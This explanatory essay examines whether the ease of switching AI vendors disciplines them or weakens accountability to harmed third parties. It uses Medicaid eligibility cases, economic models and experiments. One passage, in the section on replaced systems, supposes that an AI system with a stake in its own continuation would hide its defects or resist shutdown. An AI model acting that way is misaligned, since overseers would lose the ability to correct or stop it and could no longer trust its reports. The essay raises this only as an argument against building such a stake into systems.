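# Does being easy to replace make AI vendors fix harmful systems, or weaken accountability?

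## Two ways to hold a deployed system to account

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence buy it from a vendor, a company that develops an AI model or sells access to it. The buyer, such as a hospital, bank or government office, is the deployer, and it uses the system on its own patients, borrowers or citizens. If the system behaves badly, the deployer can often cancel the contract and buy from a competitor. People disagree about whether this freedom pushes vendors to fix harmful behaviour before they lose customers, or lets vendor and deployer end their contract without anyone being held responsible for the harm.

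The person harmed is often neither the vendor nor the deployer. A refused borrower or a misdiagnosed patient is an affected third party, meaning someone who is not the vendor's customer but whom a deployed system harms or helps. She has no contract with the vendor to cancel. Most of the difficulty arises because the deployer has the power to switch, while the third party suffers from the error.

Actual supply chains often have more links. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe a core chain of frontier model developers, application developers and users. They argue that accountability can no longer centre on the one team that built a product. Both kinds of developer count as vendors.

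### Leaving, complaining and answering

Replaceability is how cheaply and quickly a customer can move from one vendor to another. A dissatisfied customer can leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, or complain to try to change what they object to, which he called voice. Market discipline is the pressure on a vendor to behave better because it expects to lose business otherwise. It depends on exit, but nobody has to leave for it to work, as long as the vendor believes that they would.

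*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability more narrowly than everyday use does, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum need ever examine it. Explaining oneself to a forum that could never impose consequences is not enough either. Bovens considers such an account voluntary, because accountability requires that a sanction be possible, even if nobody imposes it.

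On that definition, market discipline provides consequences but may provide no other part of accountability. Deployers can cancel without giving a reason, so a vendor could lose half its customers without having to explain its conduct to anyone, and without anyone judging any particular act.

### One wrong refusal, two routes

Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim from a disabled woman who works part-time. The rules count only half of a disabled person's earnings, but the office counts all of them and writes to tell her she earns too much.

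Suppose first that a caseworker made the mistake by overlooking the disability record in the claimant's file. The claimant notices because she receives the letter, and a supervisor who samples files might notice too. When she appeals, the caseworker has to explain the decision to the supervisor, who can open the same file. The office can warn, retrain or dismiss the caseworker. It pays the arrears itself and is generally liable for wrongs its staff commit at work (vicarious liability). The supervisor can then correct the cause with training or a better form. Real offices fall well short of this. Appeals drag on, and the caseworker may have been following a bad manual. Still, each of these tasks falls to someone, and everyone involved except the claimant works for the same organisation.

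Now suppose the refusal came from an AI system the office had bought. A close real case comes from Michigan, where the consulting firm Deloitte runs the software that decides who qualifies for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* (2026) follows Marie Noon, a disabled woman whom the state refused in September 2025. According to the lawyer who helped her, the software had not registered her disability and so applied the wrong income formula. The parallel is imperfect, because this is conventional software built to each state's specifications rather than a general AI model sold to thousands of customers, but in both cases one organisation supplies the system and another uses it.

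Noon noticed the error. When she telephoned the state, she said, staff knew nothing about the programme she had applied to. Her lawyer's organisation was receiving perhaps two or three calls a month about refusals under the programme, enough for a specialist to suspect a pattern but far too few for any one claimant to see it. Yet software faults can affect many more people than a careless caseworker could. In Texas, KFF Health News reports, the federal Government Accountability Office found that eligibility-system errors had removed about 100,000 eligible people from coverage.

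Getting an explanation was harder. Noon's lawyer could not get a meeting with state officials about the underlying fault. Deloitte said that it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" for disabled people and that the states own the systems, while Michigan said it knew of no systemic issue. Both declined to answer detailed questions about her case. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that with AI systems, the party formally responsible after the fact may not be the one that controls what is needed to review an output. The benefits office could owe the claimant an explanation that only its vendor has the records to give. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators place responsibility for AI agents on the deployer, but practitioners in the study said that deployers struggle to oversee every agent and every decision.

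An office might try to restore the caseworker route by having a person sign off each refusal, but whether this works depends on how long the person has to review each one. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites the American health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly used a claim-review system to deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, even though someone was formally responsible for every denial.

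The office can sanction the vendor by imposing whatever penalties the contract allows, or by dropping it. The vendor may never face a court. When Medicaid beneficiaries sued Tennessee over its Deloitte-built system, they did not name Deloitte as a defendant, and in 2024 the judge ruled against the state. Compensation also starts with the office, which owes the benefit whatever software it used. Whether the office can recover anything from the vendor depends on the contract. Noon paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines herself before the state approved her in January 2026.

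The two routes differ most in how they deal with the cause of an error. Beverly Likens of Kentucky, whose case appears in KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (2024), lost her Medicaid coverage partly because of a system error and got it back quickly with a lawyer's help. The fault stayed in place for ten months, until Kentucky removed it through a change request that cost $522,455 and took more than 3,500 hours. Deloitte says it repairs defects without charge, but Kentucky described this one as a "limitation of the system". Similar arguments over what counts as a defect arose in Florida, where a Deloitte manager acknowledged under cross-examination that extra hours mean extra revenue. Such an arrangement can pay a vendor for its own mistakes instead of penalizing it for them, as market discipline would.

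Voice did sometimes work. In September 2024 mental health advocates warned Michigan that its system was moving disabled people into a plan covering little beyond family planning. The state sent Deloitte a change request, and the fix went in the following January. Michigan maintains that the change did not correct system errors, so the advocates did not get an explanation of what had gone wrong.

### The replaced system loses nothing

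If the office dismisses its caseworker, she loses her income and perhaps her professional standing. Knowing this beforehand may have made her check the file twice. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, bases his argument on this advance pressure. Engineers can change what an AI system does next by retraining it, restricting its tools or shutting it down, but the system has no career to protect and so no personal stake in a decision when it is made. He concedes that the pressure on people is often weak and not always fair, though it is present before they act.

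DeBardeleben doubts that building such a stake into the system would help, because a system with a strong interest in its own continuation would have reasons to hide its defects or resist shutdown. Any deterrent therefore has to act on the vendor, which can change the model, or on the deployer, which decides where to use it and how closely to watch it.

People seem to underrate another difference between dismissing a caseworker and replacing an AI model. The caseworker stops deciding claims at that office and may find it hard to get similar work, but the model keeps running for all the vendor's other customers, with the same fault unless the vendor has removed it.

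### When switching would discipline a vendor

For the threat of switching to make a vendor repair a harmful fault, six things have to hold.

1. Somebody notices the harm. The claimant sees one letter. The deployer sees thousands of decisions but may have no reason to look for wrong ones.
2. Somebody traces it to the vendor. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) takes AI hiring as its case, where data suppliers, model developers, platforms and employers all contribute to one decision. Some risks, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), arise only from the way several companies' components interact, and may not show until the system is in use.
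3. The customer minds. The office is not the one going without medicine, and a wrongful refusal even saves it money until someone appeals.
4. The customer can leave. A 2010 state audit found that Michigan could not independently run its eligibility system, because the contractor had not passed on the necessary knowledge. (The state says that it now can.) Deloitte's current contract there, worth $197.4 million, runs to 2030.
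5. A better alternative exists. Tennessee had cancelled a contract with Northrop Grumman over chronic delays before it hired Deloitte, and the judge in 2024 found the replacement system flawed as well.
6. The profit the vendor expects to lose exceeds the cost of the fix.

Suppose that each of the first five conditions has a four in five chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, which seems generous. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33, so a customer worth $1 million in profit counts for only about $330,000 in the vendor's decision. A $400,000 repair would lose money, even if it were certain to keep the customer. But a vendor that sells one model to ten such customers has about $3.3 million at stake and pays for the repair only once. Sharing a model therefore spreads a fault to more customers but also gives the vendor more reason to fix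 it. Most of that added incentive is missing for Deloitte's custom-built systems, because the company handles problems state by state.

### Two opposed answers

An old argument holds that vendors are more careful when customers can easily leave. In *Inequalities by the Policy of Europe*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith held that customers, rather than his guild, discipline a workman, because fear of losing their business "restrains his frauds and corrects his negligence". The argument has several strengths when applied to AI. A deployer can leave on suspicion alone, without proving fault in court or understanding the inside of the model, and some bad results in a trial may be enough. The threat of leaving also puts pressure in advance on the company that can change the model, as the fear of dismissal does on the caseworker. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*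 (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reaches a compatible result in a formal model, where lower switching costs lead the vendor to do more to reduce harm.

The Medicaid cases can also support the view that the ability to switch vendors improves accountability. Twenty-five states have awarded Deloitte contracts for eligibility systems, many of them large and long, and leaving is slow and expensive. On this reading, the unexplained refusals and the half-million-dollar repair happened because the vendor was hard to replace. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists concentrated market power among the conditions that shield companies from accountability rules.

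The opposite answer grants that vendors fear losing customers but denies that this fear makes them investigate or repair harmful systems. Customers who leave stop pressing the vendor with their complaints. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, Hirschman suggested that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to keep a small exit open for the critics whose voice would be most awkward. If the benefits office cancels its contract and announces a new supplier, the people whom the old system wrongly refused stay refused unless somebody reopens their files. The old vendor has lost a customer who might have pressed it to find the fault, and the manager who configured the system badly may go on to configure the next one. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and Klyman, 2025) names four possible responses to harm from AI supply chains. Changing suppliers offers prevention at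 best, and only to that office's future claimants.

The strongest form of this objection is that replaceability itself is the problem. If switching takes a week and an investigation takes six months, a busy manager will switch, and the easier switching becomes, the fewer investigations there will be. Those who think the option to leave strengthens accountability expect the reverse, because a vendor takes a complaint more seriously when it knows the customer could leave within days. The two sides disagree about whether deployers use that option to back up complaints or to avoid making them. This is partly an empirical question, and the relevant evidence would be whether departing customers tell the vendor what the fault was, whether anyone reopens the old files, and whether the remaining customers ever receive the fix.

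## What economic theory predicts when a vendor is easy to replace

Buyers often rely on sellers they cannot monitor, as employers do on workers. Two economics papers from the early 1980s show when the threat of ending the relationship keeps the seller or worker honest. In both, the threat works only if that party earns more from the relationship than it could without it. This matters for AI because whatever makes a vendor easier to replace also tends to reduce what the vendor earns from each customer.

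### What a seller has to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises. They assume that buyers cannot judge quality, beyond some minimum, before they buy. Conditions are otherwise nearly ideal for buyers, who learn the quality afterwards and tell one another at no cost. A seller that cheats one buyer therefore loses all of them permanently.

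Even so, the seller cheats if the market is perfectly competitive. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of making the good product, so an honest seller earns nothing beyond its costs and loses nothing by giving up future sales. A seller that cheats can profit for a year by selling the bad product at the good product's price. Buyers can anticipate this, so they refuse to pay for the good product and nobody makes it.

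The remedy is a higher price. Let H be the yearly profit from supplying the promised quality, G the profit in a single year of cheating, and r the yearly interest rate, which converts future money into today's. Slightly rearranged, Klein and Leffler's condition for honesty is:

H / r > G − H

The left side is today's value of earning H every year forever. The right side is the extra profit from one year of cutting corners. With r at 10%, the seller stays honest as long as a year of cheating earns less than 11 times what an honest year does. This requirement is loose, and Klein and Leffler expect most products to meet it at some price. But if H is zero, any gain from cheating can tempt the seller. Klein and Leffler compare the buyers' extra payment to "protection money".

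For an AI vendor, H is not the profit in its accounts. What counts is a customer's payments minus the costs that would stop if the customer left, mainly the computing power to run the model. Money already spent on training is gone either way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a vendor can earn that back only by charging more than its running costs. So a vendor that reports losses may still have a lot to lose with each customer. (Klein and Leffler make the same point about any investment that a firm could not resell, and treat it as a kind of collateral. A vendor's chips probably count for less, because it can rent them to someone else.)

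The condition is easier to meet when sales are growing, since the seller then has more future profit to protect. It fails for a seller that everyone knows will close on a certain date. It also depends on buyers knowing whose product they bought. If they don't, a bad product reduces sales across the industry, and the seller responsible bears only part of the loss. A benefits office using an AI application may well not know which company supplied the underlying model.

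A vendor's margin, and the honesty that depends on it, can survive easy switching. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers can switch at no cost and still get good quality, because they know what quality costs to make and refuse any price too low to make honesty worthwhile for the seller. AI customers would find this hard to copy. They would have to know the vendor's costs, and a public office that must take the lowest bid could not act on that knowledge. They would also have to want the quality in question. A benefits office might pay extra for a system that rarely crashes, but it is less clear that it would pay extra, year after year, so that fewer strangers have their claims wrongly refused.

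### What a worker has to lose

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, apply similar reasoning to dismissal. An employer cannot watch everyone all the time. A worker can do the job properly, which costs her effort, or shirk and risk that the employer catches and fires her. She does the job properly if:

q × (V_E − V_U) ≥ e

Here e is the yearly cost of effort to her, in money, and q is roughly the chance that the employer catches a shirker in a given year. V_E and V_U are what having the job and being unemployed are worth to her over her lifetime, in today's money. Suppose the effort costs her the equivalent of $10,000 a year. The job then has to be worth at least $20,000 more to her than unemployment if the employer catches half of all shirkers each year, and at least $200,000 more if it catches 5%.

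If she could walk into an equally good job the next day, V_E would equal V_U, the left side would be zero, and she would shirk however closely the employer watched. Employers respond by raising wages. When all of them do so they hire fewer people, unemployment appears, and unemployment is what gives dismissal its sting. Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the condition for the whole labour market, which amounts to:

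w ≥ z + e + (e / q) × (r + b / u)

In this version, w is the wage, z is what an unemployed person receives, b is the yearly rate at which workers lose or leave jobs for reasons other than getting caught, and u is the unemployment rate. With the same $10,000 and 50% chance of getting caught, an r of 10% and a b of 20%, the last term is $42,000 a year when unemployment is 10% and $82,000 when it is 5%. The required wage rises without limit as unemployment approaches zero.

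A high turnover rate (b) also weakens discipline, because a worker who expects to leave soon anyway has less to lose by being fired. Shapiro and Stiglitz find that a small tax on turnover would help.

They remark that a similar analysis could apply to product markets. For AI vendors, "easy to replace" can then mean two things. The worker behaves well because she would struggle to find another job. How easily the employer could replace her matters mainly because it makes the threat of firing believable. Similarly, a customer's threat to leave is believable if it could easily find another vendor, but whether leaving would hurt the vendor depends on how hard it would be to find another customer. A vendor with too little computing capacity and a queue of buyers could give the lost customer's share to the next buyer and lose almost nothing.

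The two papers also make opposite assumptions about reputation. In Klein and Leffler's market, a seller who cheats one buyer loses all of them. Shapiro and Stiglitz treat all workers as identical, so the next employer draws no conclusion from a dismissal. When a deployer cancels quietly and without giving a reason, its vendor is in a position much like that of the dismissed worker.

### A worked example

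A vendor deciding whether to repair a harmful fault faces much the same comparison as the seller and the worker. It repairs the fault for commercial reasons if:

N × p × s × (m / r) > C

The vendor has N clients. Each has a chance p of noticing the fault, and a share s of those who notice leave. The vendor earns a yearly margin m on each client (what the client pays minus what serving it costs), the discount rate is r, and the repair costs C. A client that would otherwise have stayed forever is worth m/r today.

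Easier switching raises s, which is the effect people usually have in mind. It also lowers m. Suppose that rivals sell an equally good system at running cost, and that a client can move to one of them for a one-off switching cost of S. The client will tolerate paying m more each year than the rivals charge only while m / r is below S. So the profit that the vendor loses with a departing client cannot exceed that client's switching cost. A client who can leave for $5,000 is worth at most $5,000 to the vendor. (If the vendor's system is better than its rivals', it can charge for that too, and the ceiling rises.)

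The numbers below are invented. The vendor has 1,000 clients, the repair costs $5m, the discount rate is 10%, and lost clients never come back.

| Case | Yearly margin per client | Chance of noticing | Share of noticing clients who leave | Expected loss | Does the vendor fix the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked in | $40,000 | 50% | 2% | $4m | No |
| In between | $20,000 | 50% | 20% | $20m | Yes |
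| Near-perfect switching | $500 | 50% | 60% | $1.5m | No |
| In between, but third parties bear the harm | $20,000 | 5% | 20% | $2m | No |

In the first case, each client is worth $400,000, but the vendor expects to lose only 10 of them. In the third, it expects to lose 300, but each is worth only $5,000. Only the vendor in the second case expects to lose both enough clients and enough profit on each.

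Some of these results are sensitive to the assumed numbers. The locked-in vendor would repair the fault if slightly more than 2.5% of the noticing clients left instead of 2%, and the vendor facing near-perfect switching would repair it at a margin of about $1,700 instead of $500. The results at the two extremes are more robust, because the expected loss is zero if nobody can leave (s = 0) or if competition has removed the whole margin (m = 0). Where the expected loss peaks between these extremes, and whether that peak exceeds the cost of a given repair, depends on the actual market.

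The most serious omission is probably the customers a vendor could win from its rivals. Suppose rivals with the same fault serve another 9,000 clients, half of them notice it, and 60% of those would move to a vendor that had repaired it. With near-perfect switching, the first vendor to make the repair gains 2,700 clients worth $5,000 each, or $13.5m, and the repair becomes profitable. The first three rows of the table therefore understate the case for easy switching. But clients must be able to tell which vendor has made the repair. And if every vendor expects the others to copy a repair at once, none expects to gain clients from it, and the calculation goes back to what it was.

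Other omissions make the table overstate a vendor's incentive to repair. It treats a lost client as lost for good, but a vendor in a growing market may soon find another. If the vendor in between replaces each lost client after two years, its expected loss falls from $20m to about $3.5m, which is less than the cost of the repair, so it leaves the fault unrepaired. Turnover also weakens the incentive, as it does for Shapiro and Stiglitz's workers. If 30% of clients leave every year anyway, for a cheaper or more capable model, a client is worth only $50,000 and the expected loss is $5m, the same as the cost of the repair. Constant switching for reasons unrelated to harm could therefore leave vendors with a weak incentive to fix harmful systems. How far this applies to AI depends on how often clients actually switch.

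### Complaining before leaving

The table counts only departures and leaves out any complaints customers made before leaving, which were Hirschman's main concern. A vendor that loses a customer learns that something is wrong, but it may not learn what unless the customer complained.

Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* recounts Hirschman's reply to the economist Milton Friedman, who had argued that school vouchers would let parents express their views directly, by moving their children. Hirschman answered that someone with less training in economics might think "the direct way of expressing views is to express them". He worried that exit (leaving) competes with voice (complaining). The customers who care most about quality notice a decline first and would make the most useful complaints. If leaving is easy, they leave, and the organisation keeps the customers least likely to complain.

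The same thing could happen to the vendor in the table's second row. Suppose that only 100 of its 1,000 clients check the system's decisions, and that all 100 find the fault and leave. The vendor loses $20m, but none of the remaining 900 clients checks, so the next fault will almost certainly go unnoticed and the vendor will have almost no reason to fix it. New clients who check could restore the pressure, but only if they can learn what the first 100 found.

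The reply to Hirschman is that complaints are easy to ignore when there is no threat to leave behind them. Schoppa describes two formal models that reach this conclusion, one by Scott Gehlbach (2006) and one by William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder (2017). In the second, a government takes something from a citizen, for instance by raising a tax, and the citizen can leave, complain or put up with it. The government gives way only if it needs the citizen to stay and the citizen has a realistic option to leave. Sometimes the threat works without anyone voicing it. The Wallenberg family controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market, and Swedish governments kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew the family could take its money abroad. Unlike a small benefits office, a vendor's largest client may be in a similar position.

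That model is weaker evidence against Hirschman than it first appears. It assumes that complaining always has a cost, so citizens whose cost of leaving is very low leave straight away without complaining. The same should hold for deployers. Documenting a fault properly may take several people weeks, so a deployer that can switch vendors for $5,000 saves money by leaving without complaining. If switching costs $200,000, the deployer has good reason to complain first, and the vendor can still believe that it might leave. So the threat of leaving seems to strengthen voice only when the switching cost is neither very high nor very low.

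Schoppa's own view is nearly the reverse. He expects leaders to respond when leaving is easy or impossible, but not when it is moderately difficult, because then enough people leave to weaken the protest but too few to force a change. He criticises the two formal models for assuming that people have already organised themselves, when organising is the hard part of politics. People who cannot leave are more likely to organise, because each of them has more to gain from joining in.

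Leaving that is moderately hard gives the worst result in Schoppa's account and the best in the table, mostly because the two count different things. In the models Schoppa discusses, a government loses just as much when a citizen leaves easily as when leaving is hard, so easier exit can only help the citizen. But a vendor in a competitive market loses less from each departing client as switching gets easier. The table also leaves out any voice from locked-in clients. About 500 of them notice the fault and only 10 leave, but the other 490 might combine to demand a repair.

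They seem unlikely to, because they are separate organisations that may not know of one another, and the fault mainly harms somebody else. The claimants are the ones with no alternative, because they cannot take their claim to a different state. Schoppa's argument predicts organised complaint from them, and the mental health advocates in Michigan are an example. However, their complaint goes to the benefits office and reaches the vendor only if the office passes it on. An office that has just changed vendors has little reason to do so.

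*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) models voice, or complaining to the firm, as a relational contract, an informal understanding that both sides keep because they want to go on dealing with each other. The customer complains instead of leaving, and the firm fixes the problem. In the model, this is more likely to emerge in concentrated markets, where a few firms have most of the business. Judging by the table, this may be because a firm that earns more on each customer has more reason to keep one who complains. If the same holds for AI, customers in a market with many interchangeable vendors would complain less, and vendors would respond less to complaints.

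### A model of an AI supply chain

None of this theory was written with AI in mind, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI supply chain directly. In the model, one vendor sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

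The vendor first decides how much to spend on making the model safer, for instance by collecting more safety training data. Each firm then bargains separately with the vendor over the access fee. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally the firms decide how much to produce. More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The vendor's data helps every firm but fits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data.

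In the main version of Tsoy's model, only the firms bear the losses from accidents, through fines or damaged reputations. The vendor is not liable, and its own reputation does not suffer. It still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer AI model saves the firms money and the vendor captures part of the saving through higher fees. This mechanism differs from Klein and Leffler's because the firms know how safe the AI model is when they negotiate, so the vendor has no chance to cheat.

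Tsoy finds that the vendor may invest too little in safety, because it pays the whole cost of that work but gets back only the share of the benefit that it can win in bargaining. The firms would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. Suppose that firms pay by subscription, that the vendor wins half the gains from each bargain, and that its data carries over to the firms' tasks with an exponent of one half (so 100 units of the vendor's data are as useful as 10 of a firm's own). Tsoy's formulas then imply that the vendor invests about a quarter of the amount that would maximise the combined profit of the vendor and the firms.

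This does not always make the final product less safe. As long as the firms are still adding safety training of their own, they make up for whatever the vendor leaves undone, and total safety stays the same. The result is wasteful, though, because many firms pay separately for work the vendor could have done once. Total safety falls only when the vendor is doing so much that the firms no longer add any training themselves.

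Tsoy discusses several vendors in an appendix. A firm that can turn to a second vendor has a better alternative to fall back on, so it pays the first vendor less. He concludes that investment in safety stays the same and "only the fees to the provider decrease". If that is right, both sides of the dispute over replaceability are mistaken, since easier switching would neither improve safety nor harm it. (The model by Burnat and Davidson, in which lower switching costs make the vendor do more, gives a different answer.)

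The algebra supports Tsoy up to a point. A vendor's income from a firm is a share of how much more the firm gains from the vendor's model than from the next best alternative. A better alternative reduces that difference by the same amount however much the vendor has spent on safety. It therefore doesn't change how much the vendor earns from one more dollar of safety work, which determines how much the vendor invests.

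However, this argument assumes that each vendor keeps the same number of clients, and that number matters in Tsoy's own results. Because one safety improvement benefits every client, the return on it grows with the number of clients. If two vendors split the market equally, each collects from half as many firms and, with the same invented values as before, invests a quarter of what a single vendor would. The firms may make up the difference by investing more themselves. But if they had already stopped investing, total safety falls by roughly a fifth (assuming that accident costs fall in proportion to the safety data), unless the decline is large enough to make them start again. So Tsoy's conclusion seems right when clients threaten to switch but stay with their vendor, and wrong when easy switching has divided the market among many vendors. Easy switching could instead send every client to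 the best vendor.

Tsoy also assumes that the vendor and the firm split evenly whatever the deal gains them over the alternative. If the rival's offer instead only set the most the firm would pay, the vendor would keep every extra dollar that its model is worth compared with the rival's, rather than half, and would have more reason to invest in safety. Competition between vendors would then improve safety, as defenders of competition expect.

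Tsoy's extension does not cover the near-perfect switching in the table's third row. He has to assume some obstacle to switching, because without one the vendors would undercut each other until none earned anything and they left the market. His analysis of a new competitor has the same limit. When a possible entrant promises the same level of safety as the existing vendor, the existing vendor profits only if it has enough clients to spread the cost over, so "only the fees decrease" is reassuring as long as the fees still pay for the safety work.

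Models that anyone can download and run show how threatening to leave a vendor differs from leaving. Tsoy finds that when firms could switch to such a model but don't, its availability lowers fees without changing investment. If they do switch, each firm has only the model's starting level of safety plus whatever its own safety training adds. He finds that this total is generally lower, because nobody upstream is making improvements for all of them.

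Tsoy's most important assumption, though, may be that everyone can see how safe the model is. If the firms could not tell, safety work would not raise the fee, and the vendor would have no reason to do it unless it feared losing future business. Klein and Leffler's condition would then apply, and the vendor's margin would matter a great deal. A fall in fees that is harmless in Tsoy's model could remove the vendor's reason to be careful. Tsoy also limits the analysis to fairly small, frequent errors, so it does not cover catastrophes.

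### When someone outside the contract bears the harm

Tsoy's firms care about accidents because accidents cost them money. In the last row of the table, the fault does not harm the client, so the client is less likely to notice it. The chance of noticing falls from 50% to 5%, which is below the break-even point of 12.5%, and the expected loss falls from $20m to $2m. The vendor would make the same decision whether the fault did $1m or $500m of damage to people outside the contract, because it does not count that damage in its calculation.

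Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They expect companies to invest less in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and they point out that many harms from AI fall on third parties. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the product's price does not reflect the harm to the victim. The user got what he wanted and would have no reason to leave the vendor.

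Publishing error rates would help a deployer that cares about wrongful refusals but cannot see them, but it would do little to change the behavior of one that saves money on each refusal. Such a deployer might even prefer the vendor whose system refuses more, and the easier it is to switch, the more closely vendors have to follow that preference. Market discipline makes vendors attend to deployers' interests, so whether it helps claimants depends on how far their interests match the deployers'.

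A credible threat of losing customers can also discourage caution. Bengio and colleagues note that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less careful competitors. If the vendor in the table's second row had to delay a new version by several months to make the repair, clients would be sure to notice the delay but would have only an even chance of noticing the fault. The repair saves business worth $20m and costs $5m, so the vendor would lose money by making it if more than 7.5% of all clients left because of the delay.

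The usual remedy for an externality is to make somebody pay for it. An extension of Tsoy's model makes the vendor liable for accidents. If the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the vendor, only the fees change, because the vendor passes the cost on. If the law adds liability for harm that nobody was paying for, investment in safety usually rises. It can fall if most of the new cost is for accidents that safety work can't prevent, because the product then earns less and there is less reason to improve it. So in his model it matters little whether the vendor or the deployer pays, as long as one of them does. That result depends on both sides knowing the risk and bargaining over it, which a liability cap or an untraceable fault could prevent.

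Bengio and colleagues are unsure that existing liability law can do this for AI. A harmed person may be unable to connect her harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risks, and responsibility is divided among model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Largely the same obstacles keep a deployer from knowing when to leave a vendor. One advantage of liability is that the harmed person can start the claim herself, even if she is nobody's customer.

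## Experiments and natural experiments on replaceable suppliers

In theory, a customer's threat to leave pushes a supplier to do good work only if the customer can tell when the work is bad and loses something as a result. Economists have studied markets that meet both conditions, only one, or neither. The suppliers in these studies were students in laboratories, vehicle inspectors, pollution auditors and hospitals. None was an AI vendor, though some resemble one much more than others.

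### When buyers can see what they bought

The best evidence for easy switching comes from trust games, in which one player pays first and then depends on the other's honesty. *Competition fosters trust* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2012) reports a version in which anonymous sellers cheated and buyers stayed away. Once buyers could recognise individual sellers, efficiency (the share of possible gains from trade that players achieved) quadrupled, but only to a third of the maximum. Showing buyers every seller's complete history did not raise it further. Letting sellers compete for buyers, with minimal information about past conduct, almost eliminated the problem.

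This is encouraging for AI customers, who will never have anything close to a vendor's complete record. A little information seems to have a large effect when buyers are free to act on it, but without that freedom even a lot of information has little effect.

Huck, Ruchala and Tyran (2007), in *Pricing and Trust*, added prices. They put 288 participants into groups of four buyers and four sellers for 30 rounds. In each round a buyer could purchase a good of uncertain quality or take a simple item guaranteed to be worth 20 points. The seller chose the quality after the sale, and high quality cost the seller 25 points more than low quality. Everyone could see what quality each seller had supplied in every earlier round. In half of the groups the computer assigned buyers to sellers at random, and in the other half buyers chose their sellers. Within each half, sellers set their own prices in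 half of the groups, and the price was fixed at 55 points in the rest.

| How buyers met sellers | Price | Average price | Share of buyers who bought | Share of purchases that were high quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Free | 59.60 | 36% | 60% |
| Buyers chose | Free | 47.06 | 85% | 80% |
| Random assignment | Fixed | 55 | 51% | 73% |
| Buyers chose | Fixed | 55 | 90% | 94% |

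The two fixed-price versions test replaceability most cleanly, because buyers had the same information and paid the same price in both. Letting buyers choose their seller cut the share of bad purchases from 27% to 6%.

Competition also improved quality in the free-price versions, but it pushed the price down to 47, and quality was worse than when the experimenters held the price at 55. Huck and colleagues attribute this mainly to buyers paying more attention to sellers' records at the higher price, where they had more to lose. A bad purchase left a buyer 15 points worse off than the simple item would have at a price of 55, compared with 7 points at 47. Sellers who couldn't cut prices also had only quality to compete on. The payoffs suggest another reason, the one Klein and Leffler would give. An honest seller earned 25 points per sale at a price of 55 and 17 at 47, so each customer was worth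 more to keep at the higher price. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but all of them imply that a price war among vendors would reduce the benefit of easy switching.

Each seller had to offer all its buyers the same quality in a round, much like an AI vendor that supplies one model to many customers. The experiment is a good match for a software company that uses a coding assistant on its own programs and finds out within days if the code is broken. It fits the benefits office poorly, because the office can't see how often each vendor's system has wrongly refused someone. Switching was also free in the experiment, and the software showed buyers the sellers' histories, so they didn't have to ask one another. Real deployers would have to share what they know, and they may not. In another laboratory market, participants who could pass on information about the people they had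 dealt with trusted one another more and traded more efficiently, but they shared much less when they had to compete with one another or pay to share.

### When buyers cannot tell

A credence good is a product or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The usual examples are car repairs and medical treatment, where the expert who sells the service also decides what the customer needs. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested 16 versions of such a market with 936 students.

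Each buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a serious problem and didn't know which. The seller found out after the buyer agreed to trade. A treatment that cost the seller 2 points fixed only minor problems, and one that cost 6 fixed both kinds. Having the problem fixed was worth 10 points to the buyer. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points. Groups of four buyers and four sellers played 16 rounds.

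The versions differed in four rules, which the experimenters switched on and off:

- Under liability, the seller had to fix the problem.
- Under verifiability, the seller could charge only for the treatment it had actually supplied.
- Under reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, though they could not see how those sellers had treated others.
- Under competition, buyers saw all four sellers' prices and chose among them. Otherwise the computer paired them at random.

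In the table below, "undertreated" is the share of buyers with a serious problem who got the cheap treatment.

| Protection | Market | Buyers who traded | Undertreated | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random pairs | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| None | Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| None | Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability | Random pairs | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Verifiability | Competition | 88% | 53% | 34% |
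| Verifiability | Competition and reputation | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | Random pairs | 82% | impossible | 84% |
| Liability | Competition | 99% | impossible | 92% |
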